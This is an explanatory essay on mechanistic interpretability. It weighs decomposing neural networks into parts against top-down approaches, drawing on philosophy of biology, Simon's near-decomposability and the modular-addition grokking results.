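# Understanding neural networks by taking them apart: what studying the parts separately shows and what it loses

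## What it means to take a network apart and study a part in isolation

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets by repeatedly correcting them on data. The people who build a network choose the training procedure but not the method the trained network uses to solve a problem, and they usually do not know what that method is. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find it by examining the computations inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces its questions back at least to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton and others asked how a network spreads one concept over many units. The present programme grew largely out of work on image models around 2020.

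*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's usual procedure in three steps. Researchers break the network into simpler components, form hypotheses about what each component does and how the components interact, and then test the hypotheses. The review says the aim is to "decompose a neural network and study its parts in isolation". Critics of reductionist biology have long objected that parts which interact cannot be understood one at a time. This objection applies much more strongly to studying the parts in isolation than to decomposing the network.

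### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, takes in text and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. A table turns each token in the text into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. For each position in the text, the model then keeps a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream.

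Each layer of the model contains two kinds of component that read from the stream and add to it. An attention head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, and brings over a mixture of information from those positions in proportion to the weights. An MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") is a bank of simple units called neurons; it works within one position and transforms whatever that position's vector holds. If x is the stream on entry to a layer, A the combined output of the layer's attention heads and M the output of its MLP, then, in the form that *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives, the layer computes

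x′ = x + A(x)

x″ = x′ + M(x′)

and passes x″ to the next layer. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities.

Since components only add, the final vector is exactly the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of every head and MLP layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this view central to its analysis. It also showed that the heads of a layer, which engineers normally write as one stacked matrix operation, are equivalent to separate heads running in parallel and adding their results. This ready-made division into separate terms is a large part of why transformers look so inviting to take apart.

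However, the items depend on one another. M acts on x′, which contains what the heads have just written, so removing a head in an early layer gives every later component a different vector to read, and each may then write something different. The components also share limited space in the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a fifty-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons lie upstream as there are dimensions to carry their results. They saw hints that some heads and neurons serve mainly to free space by erasing what others wrote. Describing what such a component does seems to require mentioning the component whose output it erases.

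### Why a single neuron makes a poor unit

The neuron is the obvious candidate for a part, and early researchers treated it as one, following the neuroscience doctrine that the individual nerve cell is the unit of function. This did not work well because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads, and they consider whole layers too coarse a unit. Some researchers still defend the neuron as a unit, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

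The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations (the values the network computes on a given input) that represents one property of the input or one step of the computation. For example, a layer with two neurons can store three features by assigning them directions 120 degrees apart in the plane: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). A later layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a threshold at zero removes the two false ones. If the first and second are both present, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both features are detected, but at half strength.

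The scheme therefore works as long as features seldom occur together. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for far more features, because it can hold a great many directions that are almost perpendicular. Anyone who inspects only the first neuron in the example will find that it responds to all three features and will call it polysemantic. Even the features are not fully independent, because how strongly one registers depends on whether another is present.

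In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) explains why studying parts in isolation matters by comparing a neural network to a compiled program. A programmer who reverse-engineers the program makes progress by dividing a huge block of memory into variables, each with its own meaning. Olah holds that network activations likewise have to be broken into "independently understandable pieces", and considers this essential to mechanistic interpretability. One of Olah's definitions of a feature is any of the independent units that the activations divide into. This definition makes independence part of what "feature" means, but leaves open whether networks contain such units.

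The word "feature" has a second ambiguity. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers use it both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for what it represents in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Only the first use matters for taking networks apart.

### The sparse autoencoder

To recover features from superposition, many researchers train a small additional network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), on activations collected from the model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. In its common form, with x now standing for the activation vector under study, it computes

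f = ReLU(Ex + a)

x̂ = Df + b

and training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets a and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first line is the encoder. It gives each dictionary entry, or latent, a score fᵢ, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the vector by multiplying each latent's direction, a column of D, by its score and adding the results. The first term of the training loss penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of latents, with λ setting their relative weight. Training usually holds the columns of D to a fixed length, since otherwise it could lower the penalty by shrinking the scores and lengthening the columns to compensate. An ordinary autoencoder has a narrow middle layer, whereas a sparse autoencoder's middle layer has many more units than the model's own layers, as *When the Coffee Feature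 Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains. The penalty keeps most of these units inactive on any one input.

A latent is a candidate feature and may not match anything the network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that the method requires its user to assume that features are directions and that few are active at once, even though it looks free of theory. In practice, the dictionary leaves out a nonzero remainder, x − x̂.

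### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a set of components, with the connections among them, that researchers think carries out a particular task. The standard small example contains an induction head, Elhage and colleagues' name for an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and A has just occurred again, the circuit raises the probability of B. At each position, a head in an earlier layer records the preceding token. The induction head, in a later layer, uses those records to find the position just after the previous A and copies the token there. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, which makes sense because an induction head needs the records from the earlier layer.

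Researchers mostly test such explanations with three interventions. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input, and measures the change in output. Activation patching copies an activation recorded on one input into a run on a different input to see whether the output changes accordingly. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations during a run to shift the model's behaviour in a particular way.

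Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding to test whether a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property. Removing that information must make the model worse at the task, and patching it in where it does not belong must make the model mistake the input in a predictable way. The second and third conditions depend on how the rest of the network uses the pattern, so studying the pattern alone cannot establish them.

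### Three claims called reductionism

Critics who call this work reductionist may mean several different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reductionism in Biology* (2008, revised 2023) distinguishes an ontological, a methodological and an epistemic claim. The ontological claim is that a living system consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions. The methodological claim is that biologists do best to study living systems at the lowest possible level, often by dividing them into parts. The epistemic claim, in the version relevant here, is that the behaviour of the parts explains the behaviour of the whole. None of the three straightforwardly entails another.

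Almost nobody disputes the first claim, about what a system consists of, but it settles very little about how to study the system. The encyclopedia describes the claim as the default stance among philosophers and biologists. It is, if anything, easier to grant for a neural network, because engineers have the complete list of weights and can compute the output for any input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use networks to illustrate the pitfalls of reductionism, since researchers know every elementary part to arbitrary precision and still do not understand the system.

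Researchers disagree about the other two claims, and an example from Kaiser (2011), in *The Limits of Reductionism in the Life Sciences*, shows how the claims differ. Microbiologists who study virulence, the degree to which a microbe causes disease, agree that microbes consist of molecules. They disagree about method: whether to look for microbial traits linked to virulence one by one and apart from any host. They also disagree about explanation: whether a list of such traits would account for the way virulence varies from host to host. A researcher could accept the method but doubt that the resulting list would explain this variation.

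In 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott accused interpretability research of reductionism. Williams and colleagues think researchers can safely dismiss the charge, because a mechanistic explanation can stop at any level and need not treat lower levels as more real or more important. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the field insists on explaining everything by weights and neurons, but it does not address the worry about interaction. A researcher could choose large, high-level components and still go wrong by studying each one in isolation.

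### Kaiser's three methods

Kaiser, a philosopher of biology, identified three methods in the work of biologists accused of reductionism. The first is decomposition, the division of a system into parts. For example, biologists explain sickle-cell anaemia by tracing it from a mutated gene to altered haemoglobin to misshapen red blood cells. The parts can also be larger than molecules, as when an ecologist explains a population's density by the size and growth of individual organisms.

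The second method is to focus on factors inside the system and ignore or simplify its surroundings. A textbook account of muscle contraction describes in detail how filaments slide past one another within the fibre, but reduces the long chain of nerve events that triggers this to an "incoming neuronal signal". The method can fail. Brigandt (2016), reviewing Kaiser's later book *Reductive Explanation in the Biological Sciences*, cites her discussion of protein folding, which often depends on helper molecules, called chaperones, outside the folding protein.

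The third method is the study of parts in isolation. Kaiser proposes that a part is in isolation when an investigator studies it in vitro, detached from the system it belongs to, rather than in situ, in its place within that system. An enzyme in a test tube counts as isolated even when the substance it acts on is there too. Isolation cannot mean separation from everything else, because experimenters rarely do that and it would tell them almost nothing about how a part interacts, so a critic who attacked it would be attacking a straw man.

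A reductive explanation in Kaiser's sense can include any number of interactions, as long as investigators could have discovered each one in vitro. Isolating parts causes problems in what philosophers call integrated systems, where the organisation of the whole helps determine the properties of the parts, so a part may behave differently once someone takes it out. The problems are much smaller in near-decomposable systems, where parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them.

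Kaiser argues that a reductive explanation must have the third feature, while the second is common but not necessary. Brigandt doubts that biologists' varied usage supports one true definition, and suggests treating the features as separate properties, each with its own consequences. Brigandt's approach seems more useful for neural networks, because studies of them combine the methods in different ways.

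### The same methods in a network

Decomposition has the plainest counterpart. Researchers who divide a model into heads, neurons or SAE latents are decomposing it, whatever they do next.

Focusing on internal factors corresponds to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call model-level explanation. Users usually interact with a system that combines the network with a rule for choosing among the predicted tokens, and that may also include search tools, stored instructions or other models. Interpretability researchers, however, generally explain the network's output for a given text and treat the text as an input condition, much as the physiologist treats the nerve signal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining one network may explain little of what the system does when several models work together, or when a direction in the network merely points to a process elsewhere in the system.

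The clearest case of studying a part in isolation is reading a component's function from its weights. Elhage and colleagues did this for small transformers without MLP layers. For a one-layer model, they expanded the computation into a sum of paths, with one path running directly from the input token to the output scores and one through each head. Each head's weights yield two tables, both with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The first gives how strongly the head's attention at a given token favours each possible earlier token, and the second gives how attending to a token changes the output scores. Computing these tables doesn't require running any text through the model, and Elhage and colleagues hold that each path can be "reasoned about independently".

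In a one-layer model, the tables describe very nearly what the head does in the full model, because the head reads only the original token vectors and its output goes straight to the final scores. (The tokens in a text compete for the head's attention, so the first table gives preferences, not final weights.) In a deeper model, the head also reads whatever earlier components have written. The tables then describe its response to a simplified input that it may never receive in operation, so the results may or may not hold in the full model.

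Kaiser's test also separates interactions between components into those that pass and those that fail. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one component by the input weights of a later one to obtain "virtual weights", which measure how strongly the later component reads the earlier one's output. This interaction passes the test because the calculation doesn't require running the model. In general, though, finding out whether the later component's output would change if a third component were switched off requires running the whole network.

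Researchers can also decompose a network without isolating any part of it. For example, they can ablate a single head while the model processes ordinary text and let every later component recompute, so the measured effect includes the rest of the network's response. They can do the same with an SAE latent by changing its activation, decoding the result back into the residual stream and running the remaining layers. An experimenter can isolate a head partially by changing it while holding all the others at values recorded from an earlier run, which captures the head's direct effect and keeps the other heads from responding. Reading a head's weights, freezing the other heads and letting the whole model respond all use the same decomposition into heads, but they isolate the head to different degrees.

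Kaiser observes that decomposition and isolation are frequently entangled in biological practice. In a neural network, researchers can largely separate the two because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, they can intervene at any point and as precisely as they please. The objection that parts behave differently out of context therefore counts against conclusions drawn from weights alone or from runs with the neighbouring parts frozen. A critic of an ablation in a freely running model needs a different argument, such as that the chosen units are the wrong ones or that effects measured one at a time do not combine into the behaviour of the whole.

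## The case for understanding the parts first

Researchers who study networks part by part usually accept that the parts interact, but they think a person can make sense of the interactions only after learning what the parts are. Sharkey and colleagues, who give a full statement of the method, set a demanding standard for success. By their definition, a person understands a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. A catalogue of labelled components would not meet this standard unless someone could put the components back together.

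### Decompose, describe, validate

Researchers repeat the steps of decomposing, describing and testing, and when a test fails, they revise either the description or the division. A good description covers both what activates a component and how its activity affects the rest of the network. To find out what activates a component, researchers commonly collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for something they share. This method is quick but easy to get wrong. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which people gave very different meanings to the same directions in BERT, an early language model, depending on which collection of text supplied the examples. Sharkey and colleagues also think the field has too often treated such descriptions as conclusions rather than guesses.

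Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, were more careful with a family of neurons in the image model InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at its own angle. Part of their evidence is that images generated to excite one of these neurons come out as curves, and that when a curve rotates, one detector gradually stops firing as the next one starts. Further evidence comes from the connections, since the weights from an earlier curve detector are laid out along a curve, and later neurons for circles and spirals use the detectors' output. The researchers also set the weights of a replacement by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm, and it largely mimicked the original.

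One of the best examples of parts-first research relies heavily on a component's neighbours. The cycle also lets researchers revise their account of what the parts are, which makes it less rigid than critics sometimes suppose. Its weak point is probably testing, because testing one component at a time can miss interactions.

### Cells and compiled programs

Olah and colleagues compare their approach to the arrival of the microscope, which let people see cells and begin a new kind of inquiry rather than just a more careful zoology. They propose that features are the fundamental units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. They modelled these claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann was right that the cell is the unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a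 building block, but badly wrong that cells form much as crystals do. Olah and colleagues acknowledge this error and argue that a strong claim is worth stating even if it may turn out false.

The comparison with biology shows how much researchers can learn by choosing a good unit to study. It is not evidence that neural networks have such a unit, and this kind of research has had mixed results in biology.

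Olah's comparison of a neural network to a compiled program explains how anyone could understand a function with so many possible inputs. A text of only ten tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10⁴⁷ forms, so nobody can learn what a language model does by going through its inputs. A programmer faced with an unfamiliar program can't do this either, and instead reads the code, which is vastly shorter than a table of every input and output. The weights of a network are likewise a finite description of everything it does. But a weight only shows how strongly one quantity affects another, so a reader can't interpret it without knowing what the two quantities represent. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides by Olah, therefore proposes understanding all the neurons first, and then the weights connecting them.

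How easily we can understand a weight depends on the units it connects. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another neuron with five, the weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. If each unit has one meaning, each weight does too. For this reason, Olah thinks understandable features matter more than modularity, the division of a system into largely separate blocks. A program written as one giant function is hard to follow, but one whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables would be much harder.

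Programs, however, have the advantage that people write them for other people to read. Olah thinks this only partly explains why memory is usually tidy. Hardware also runs faster when each stretch of memory holds one thing, and the functions that layers apply to each neuron separately may similarly make a feature more likely to get its own neuron. Polysemantic neurons suggest that this effect is often too weak.

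### The argument from necessity

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes the inside of a modern model as vast matrices of billions of numbers. Nobody can think about that many numbers at once, so any account a person can follow must consist of pieces, each of which they can understand while keeping only a few others in mind.

This argument is sound, but its conclusion is about a kind of account, and a network may have no accurate account of that kind. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the whole field as guided by the belief that networks have a mechanistic description humans can understand, and notes that researchers have not agreed on how to define one formally.

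Small pieces are also not enough if there are too many of them. Amodei reports that Anthropic, the company he runs, found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts. Reading one label a second without a break, a person would need almost a year for 30 million and more than 30 years for a billion. The pieces have to form larger groups, and a reader has to be able to study one group while ignoring most of what happens inside the others.

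### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, who worked on organisations, economics and early artificial intelligence, gave reasons to expect this sort of structure in complex systems generally. He argued that most complex systems in nature are hierarchies, made up of subsystems that have subsystems of their own.

Simon began with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Tempus's watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down unfinished to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the assembly he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus finishes about 44 watches in every million attempts, while Hora completes nine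 in ten of his sub-assemblies. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives a ratio nearer 2,000, which hardly affects the point. Simon thought that evolution works under similar conditions. Complex forms arise far faster when there are stable intermediate forms to build on, so most of the complex forms we find were built that way.

### Rooms and cubicles

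Simon then asked how such systems behave. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and each room is divided into cubicles by partitions that insulate badly. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room will be at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly one temperature.

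A table of the rates at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles has its large entries in square blocks, one for each room, with only zeros and small numbers outside the blocks. Simon called such a matrix nearly decomposable. He stated two propositions about systems of this kind:

- In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others.
- In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

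In the building, the aggregate is a room's average temperature. Once the temperatures of the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough.

An example with four cubicles in a row shows where the two timescales come from. Cubicles 1 and 2 form one room, and cubicles 3 and 4 form the other. Each cubicle has a heat capacity of one unit. The conductances, meaning the heat that flows per unit of time for each degree of temperature difference, are as follows.

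| | Cubicle 1 | Cubicle 2 | Cubicle 3 | Cubicle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubicle 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cubicle 2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0 |
| Cubicle 3 | 0 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| Cubicle 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

Ignore the wall between the rooms for a moment. If D is the difference between cubicles 1 and 2, one cools at rate D while the other warms at rate D, so

dD/dt = −2D

and the difference fades at a rate of 2. Now treat each room as a single body with a heat capacity of 2. If G is the difference between the room averages, heat crosses the wall at 0.01G, each average moves by half of that, and

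dG/dt = −0.01G

Solving all four equations together gives rates of 2.01, 2 and 0.00995, so the shortcut introduces very little error. If the cubicles start at 30, 10, 20 and 0 degrees, the first room should settle at 20 and the second at 10 when each is taken alone. After 3 units of time, the true temperatures are 19.95, 19.85, 10.15 and 10.05. The two rooms take about 300 units to come within half a degree of each other.

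The shortcut works only because the wall is thick. If the middle conductance is 1 instead of 0.01, the rates become 3.41, 2 and 0.59, and there is no period in which the rooms have settled internally but have barely affected each other. Studying the first room alone would then give wrong answers almost from the start.

### How far this transfers to networks

Simon thought that near-decomposability largely explains why people can understand complex systems. But he also admitted that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all thinkable ones, and that complex systems without a hierarchy might escape our understanding. He believed that nature contains many decomposable systems because of how they evolve. The parts-first view needs some reason to think that trained networks are decomposable too, and Simon's arguments give less support for this than they might seem to.

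His two propositions describe systems that settle over time, but a transformer runs through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. Each head or MLP layer writes to a given position once, so a group of components has no short run in which to reach its own equilibrium before the others act on it.

In a version of the idea that doesn't involve time, components might interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. This could well be true of some networks, but the architecture does not guarantee it. The residual stream lets any component affect any later one, so any separation between groups has to come from training. Training can produce it because a component may ignore most of what the stream carries. Many weak links can also add up. Suppose a head receives a signal of strength 1 from its own group and a signal of strength 0.01 from each of 1,000 components outside it.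 If the outside signals have random signs, their total will typically have a magnitude of about 0.3, but if they all have the same sign, it will be 10.

Of these arguments, the watchmaker argument applies least well to neural networks. When training pauses, the weights keep their values, so a half-built mechanism is not lost. Training then adjusts all the weights together in small steps toward lower error, and a mechanism spread thinly over the whole network may survive this as easily as a compact one. Training may still favour compact mechanisms, but for reasons other than the one Simon gives.

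Simon had reservations about studying parts alone. He said that inferring the properties of a complex whole from its parts and their laws of interaction is "not a trivial matter", and that a reductionist in principle may be a holist in practice.

### A network taken apart and put back together

The parts-first view has at least one clear success. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Their main model had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and memorised them early, but it began to answer the remaining pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, and then rather suddenly. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

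Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by rotating around circles. The table of token vectors turns each input number a into sin(wa) and cos(wa), where w = 2πk/113, for a handful of frequencies k. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two inputs using

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

and the output weights give each candidate answer c a score built from

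cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc

This last quantity reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would separate the candidates poorly. With k = 14, an answer wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. The network adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

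The researchers checked this account in several ways. They showed that the map from neurons to output scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder under 0.55% of its size. Along these directions, the predicted functions of a+b explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. When the researchers replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using sines and cosines of one frequency, the loss, a measure of error, rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

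These checks are much stronger evidence than a set of plausible labels. They also show something very like Simon's blocks, although nobody designed them. Most neurons belong to a single frequency and write only to that frequency's outputs, so five groups of neurons work almost separately, and the network adds up their results at the end.

Knowing which frequencies mattered also let Nanda and colleagues measure the adding mechanism during training. It grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on unseen pairs stayed flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks the weights, removed what remained of the memorised answers. The network did not generalise without weight decay or some similar pressure. This suggests that training can favour compact mechanisms for a reason quite different from Simon's, at least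 on this task.

The result gives less clear support for studying parts in isolation. A single neuron's activity is a wave across the possible inputs, which suggests little about addition until one knows what the output weights do with it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how the neurons multiply sines and cosines when each can only add up its inputs and replace negative totals with zero. Neurons of the same frequency have different offsets φ, and their weighted sum approximates an integral over φ that equals ⅔ cos k(a+b−c), where k now stands for the frequency w. Each neuron is like one of the thin strips used to estimate the area under a curve, and its role makes sense only as part of that sum.

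### How far complete accounts have reached

Most of the progress since 2023 has been on closely related problems. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach from modular addition to other group operations, such as applying one reordering of a set after another. Sharkey and colleagues list it among the cases where researchers using different approaches reached different interpretations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that Zhong and colleagues found networks can learn algorithms for modular addition other than the one first described, including one they called "pizza", and can run several in parallel. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these differences are superficial. They describe one abstract algorithm that covers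 both transformers and simpler networks, and they extend the explanation to networks with several layers.

Multiplication looked harder to explain than addition, because the frequencies that make addition simple give a dense, unreadable picture of a network that multiplies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the wrong choice of decomposition. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis uses waves over the exponents, the network becomes readable and turns out to be adding them. This favours the parts-first view, since a better decomposition recovered a simple account. But it also makes the view hard to refute, because any unreadable result may reflect the wrong decomposition.

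The network in that work still has one layer and multiplies modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues warned in 2023 that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models use more and larger circuits. Nobody has since produced an account of a whole language model that is complete in the same sense. Attribution graphs, the most ambitious tool for large models, trace the steps behind one response at a time.

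Some of the method's main supporters have changed their priorities. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular problems directly. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main goal had been to understand models fully by decomposing them, but it now gives priority to work that can help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Lindsey's stated reasons include the urgency of present safety problems, so the change is not simply an admission that decomposition failed.

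Cammarata has become more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the early evidence of tangled neurons, and that people can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. The essay also returns to the neuron that responds to cats and cars. *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, had specifically denied that this neuron detected anything the two have in common. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay.

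The same report quotes the sceptics Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is currently understood. Hilton and Cammarata may be measuring different things, because a person can have a readable label for a neuron without knowing how the network uses it. Such labels can still be useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen by their labels and effects generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on examples. But even a correct label for every neuron in a large model would complete only the first half of Olah's plan, because the weights connecting the neurons would still need explaining.

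## The case for starting from the whole

Other researchers think we should start with the network's overall activity, rather than label components first and explain their connections afterwards. In the strongest form of their view, the properties people most want to understand in a network, such as whether it is answering honestly, belong to the joint activity of very many components. They accept that the components produce this activity, but argue that many different arrangements of components could produce the same collective pattern. Describing the pattern directly may therefore give a shorter account that also applies to other networks.

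### Anderson's molecules

Much of this view goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson. In *More Is Different* (1972), he accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but rejected what he called the "constructionist" hypothesis, that someone who knew these laws could reconstruct the world from them.

One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through the base to the other side, which it does about 30 billion times a second. Over time it therefore spends equally long on each side, as the symmetry of the laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it turns inside out at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it turning inside out at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule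 from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, keeps the same twist permanently. All these molecules obey the same laws, but generalising from ammonia would lead to the wrong conclusion about sugar.

Superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, took longer to explain. According to Anderson, physicists had every fundamental law they needed 30 years before anyone explained it. He thought it was difficult because the new state of matter was of an unexpected kind and very hard to picture.

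Anderson expected synthesis, going from parts to whole, to be "all but impossible", but he thought analysis could be fruitful in many ways, and he gave the reduction of genetics to biochemistry as an example. His essay is a good argument for learning what the whole does before tracing it to the parts, but not for ignoring the parts.

### Hard to derive or impossible to derive

People use the word "emergence" for two different claims, which philosophers call weak and strong emergence. Weak emergence is the claim that properties of the whole are hard to derive from the parts, perhaps so hard that the only way to find them is to run the entire system and watch. Strong emergence is the claim that nobody could derive them from the parts even in principle.

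A computer derives a network's outputs from its weights every time someone uses the model, so the stronger claim, that the outputs can't be derived from the parts, is false. But a researcher who has run the model on one prompt must still run it again to learn what it does on the next.

The case for starting from the whole needs only the weaker claim. If tracing a behaviour to its components would take too long to be practical, a reliable higher-level description is useful even if someone could eventually have derived it from those components.

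### Checking Hendrycks and Hiscott's premises

Hendrycks and Hiscott applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They argue that neural networks are complex systems, with countless weak nonlinear connections among a huge number of components. Scientists who study such systems begin with large-scale properties. Meteorologists, for instance, do not track every molecule in the air. Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the returns from more than a decade of working up from neurons and circuits to be "roughly nonexistent", and they conclude that interpretability should work from the top down.

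The premise about connections is partly right. Networks have a huge number of them, and *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes how attention links the tokens in a text nonlinearly, in a way that can amplify small disturbances. It is less clear that the connections are weak, and weakness alone would not help the argument, because weak links between groups are what allowed Simon to study one room at a time. The weak links would also have to add up to something large, which researchers can establish only by measuring interaction effects.

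Weather forecasting programs do not track molecules, but they do divide the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and calculate what passes between neighbouring boxes. The example therefore supports studying larger parts more than it supports giving up on parts. Molecules are also an imperfect comparison for neurons, because molecules of the same gas are interchangeable, whereas training can give each neuron a different function.

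The third premise, that bottom-up work has a poor record, rests on five examples: images generated to excite single neurons, saliency maps, the misleading neurons in BERT, a study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and sparse autoencoders. Some of this evidence is solid. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also reports that saliency maps can look convincing even after the model's weights have been randomised. But a saliency map marks the parts of an input that seem to matter for the output. Producing one does not involve dividing the network into components with separate roles, so the failure of saliency maps is little evidence against decomposition.

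The Chinchilla study is more relevant. Researchers at Google DeepMind needed months to find a group of components involved in one task, and the group performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. The company also gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. However, researchers have fully explained how a network does modular addition, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attribution graphs give satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts. It was reasonable in 2025 to call the returns disappointing for the effort, but "roughly nonexistent" was an exaggeration.

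Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. They doubt that a model can be compressed that far without losing the unusual cases in which risks often arise. This is a strong objection to any promise of a complete explanation in a paragraph, but it applies at least as strongly to top-down descriptions, which usually leave out even more.

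Their last piece of evidence is that models often behave much the same after entire layers are removed. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, had introduced their preferred alternative. It drew the bolder conclusion from such findings that circuits probably cannot fully explain networks, "even in principle". This is not quite strong emergence, since the weights could determine everything a network does even if no set of circuits explained it.

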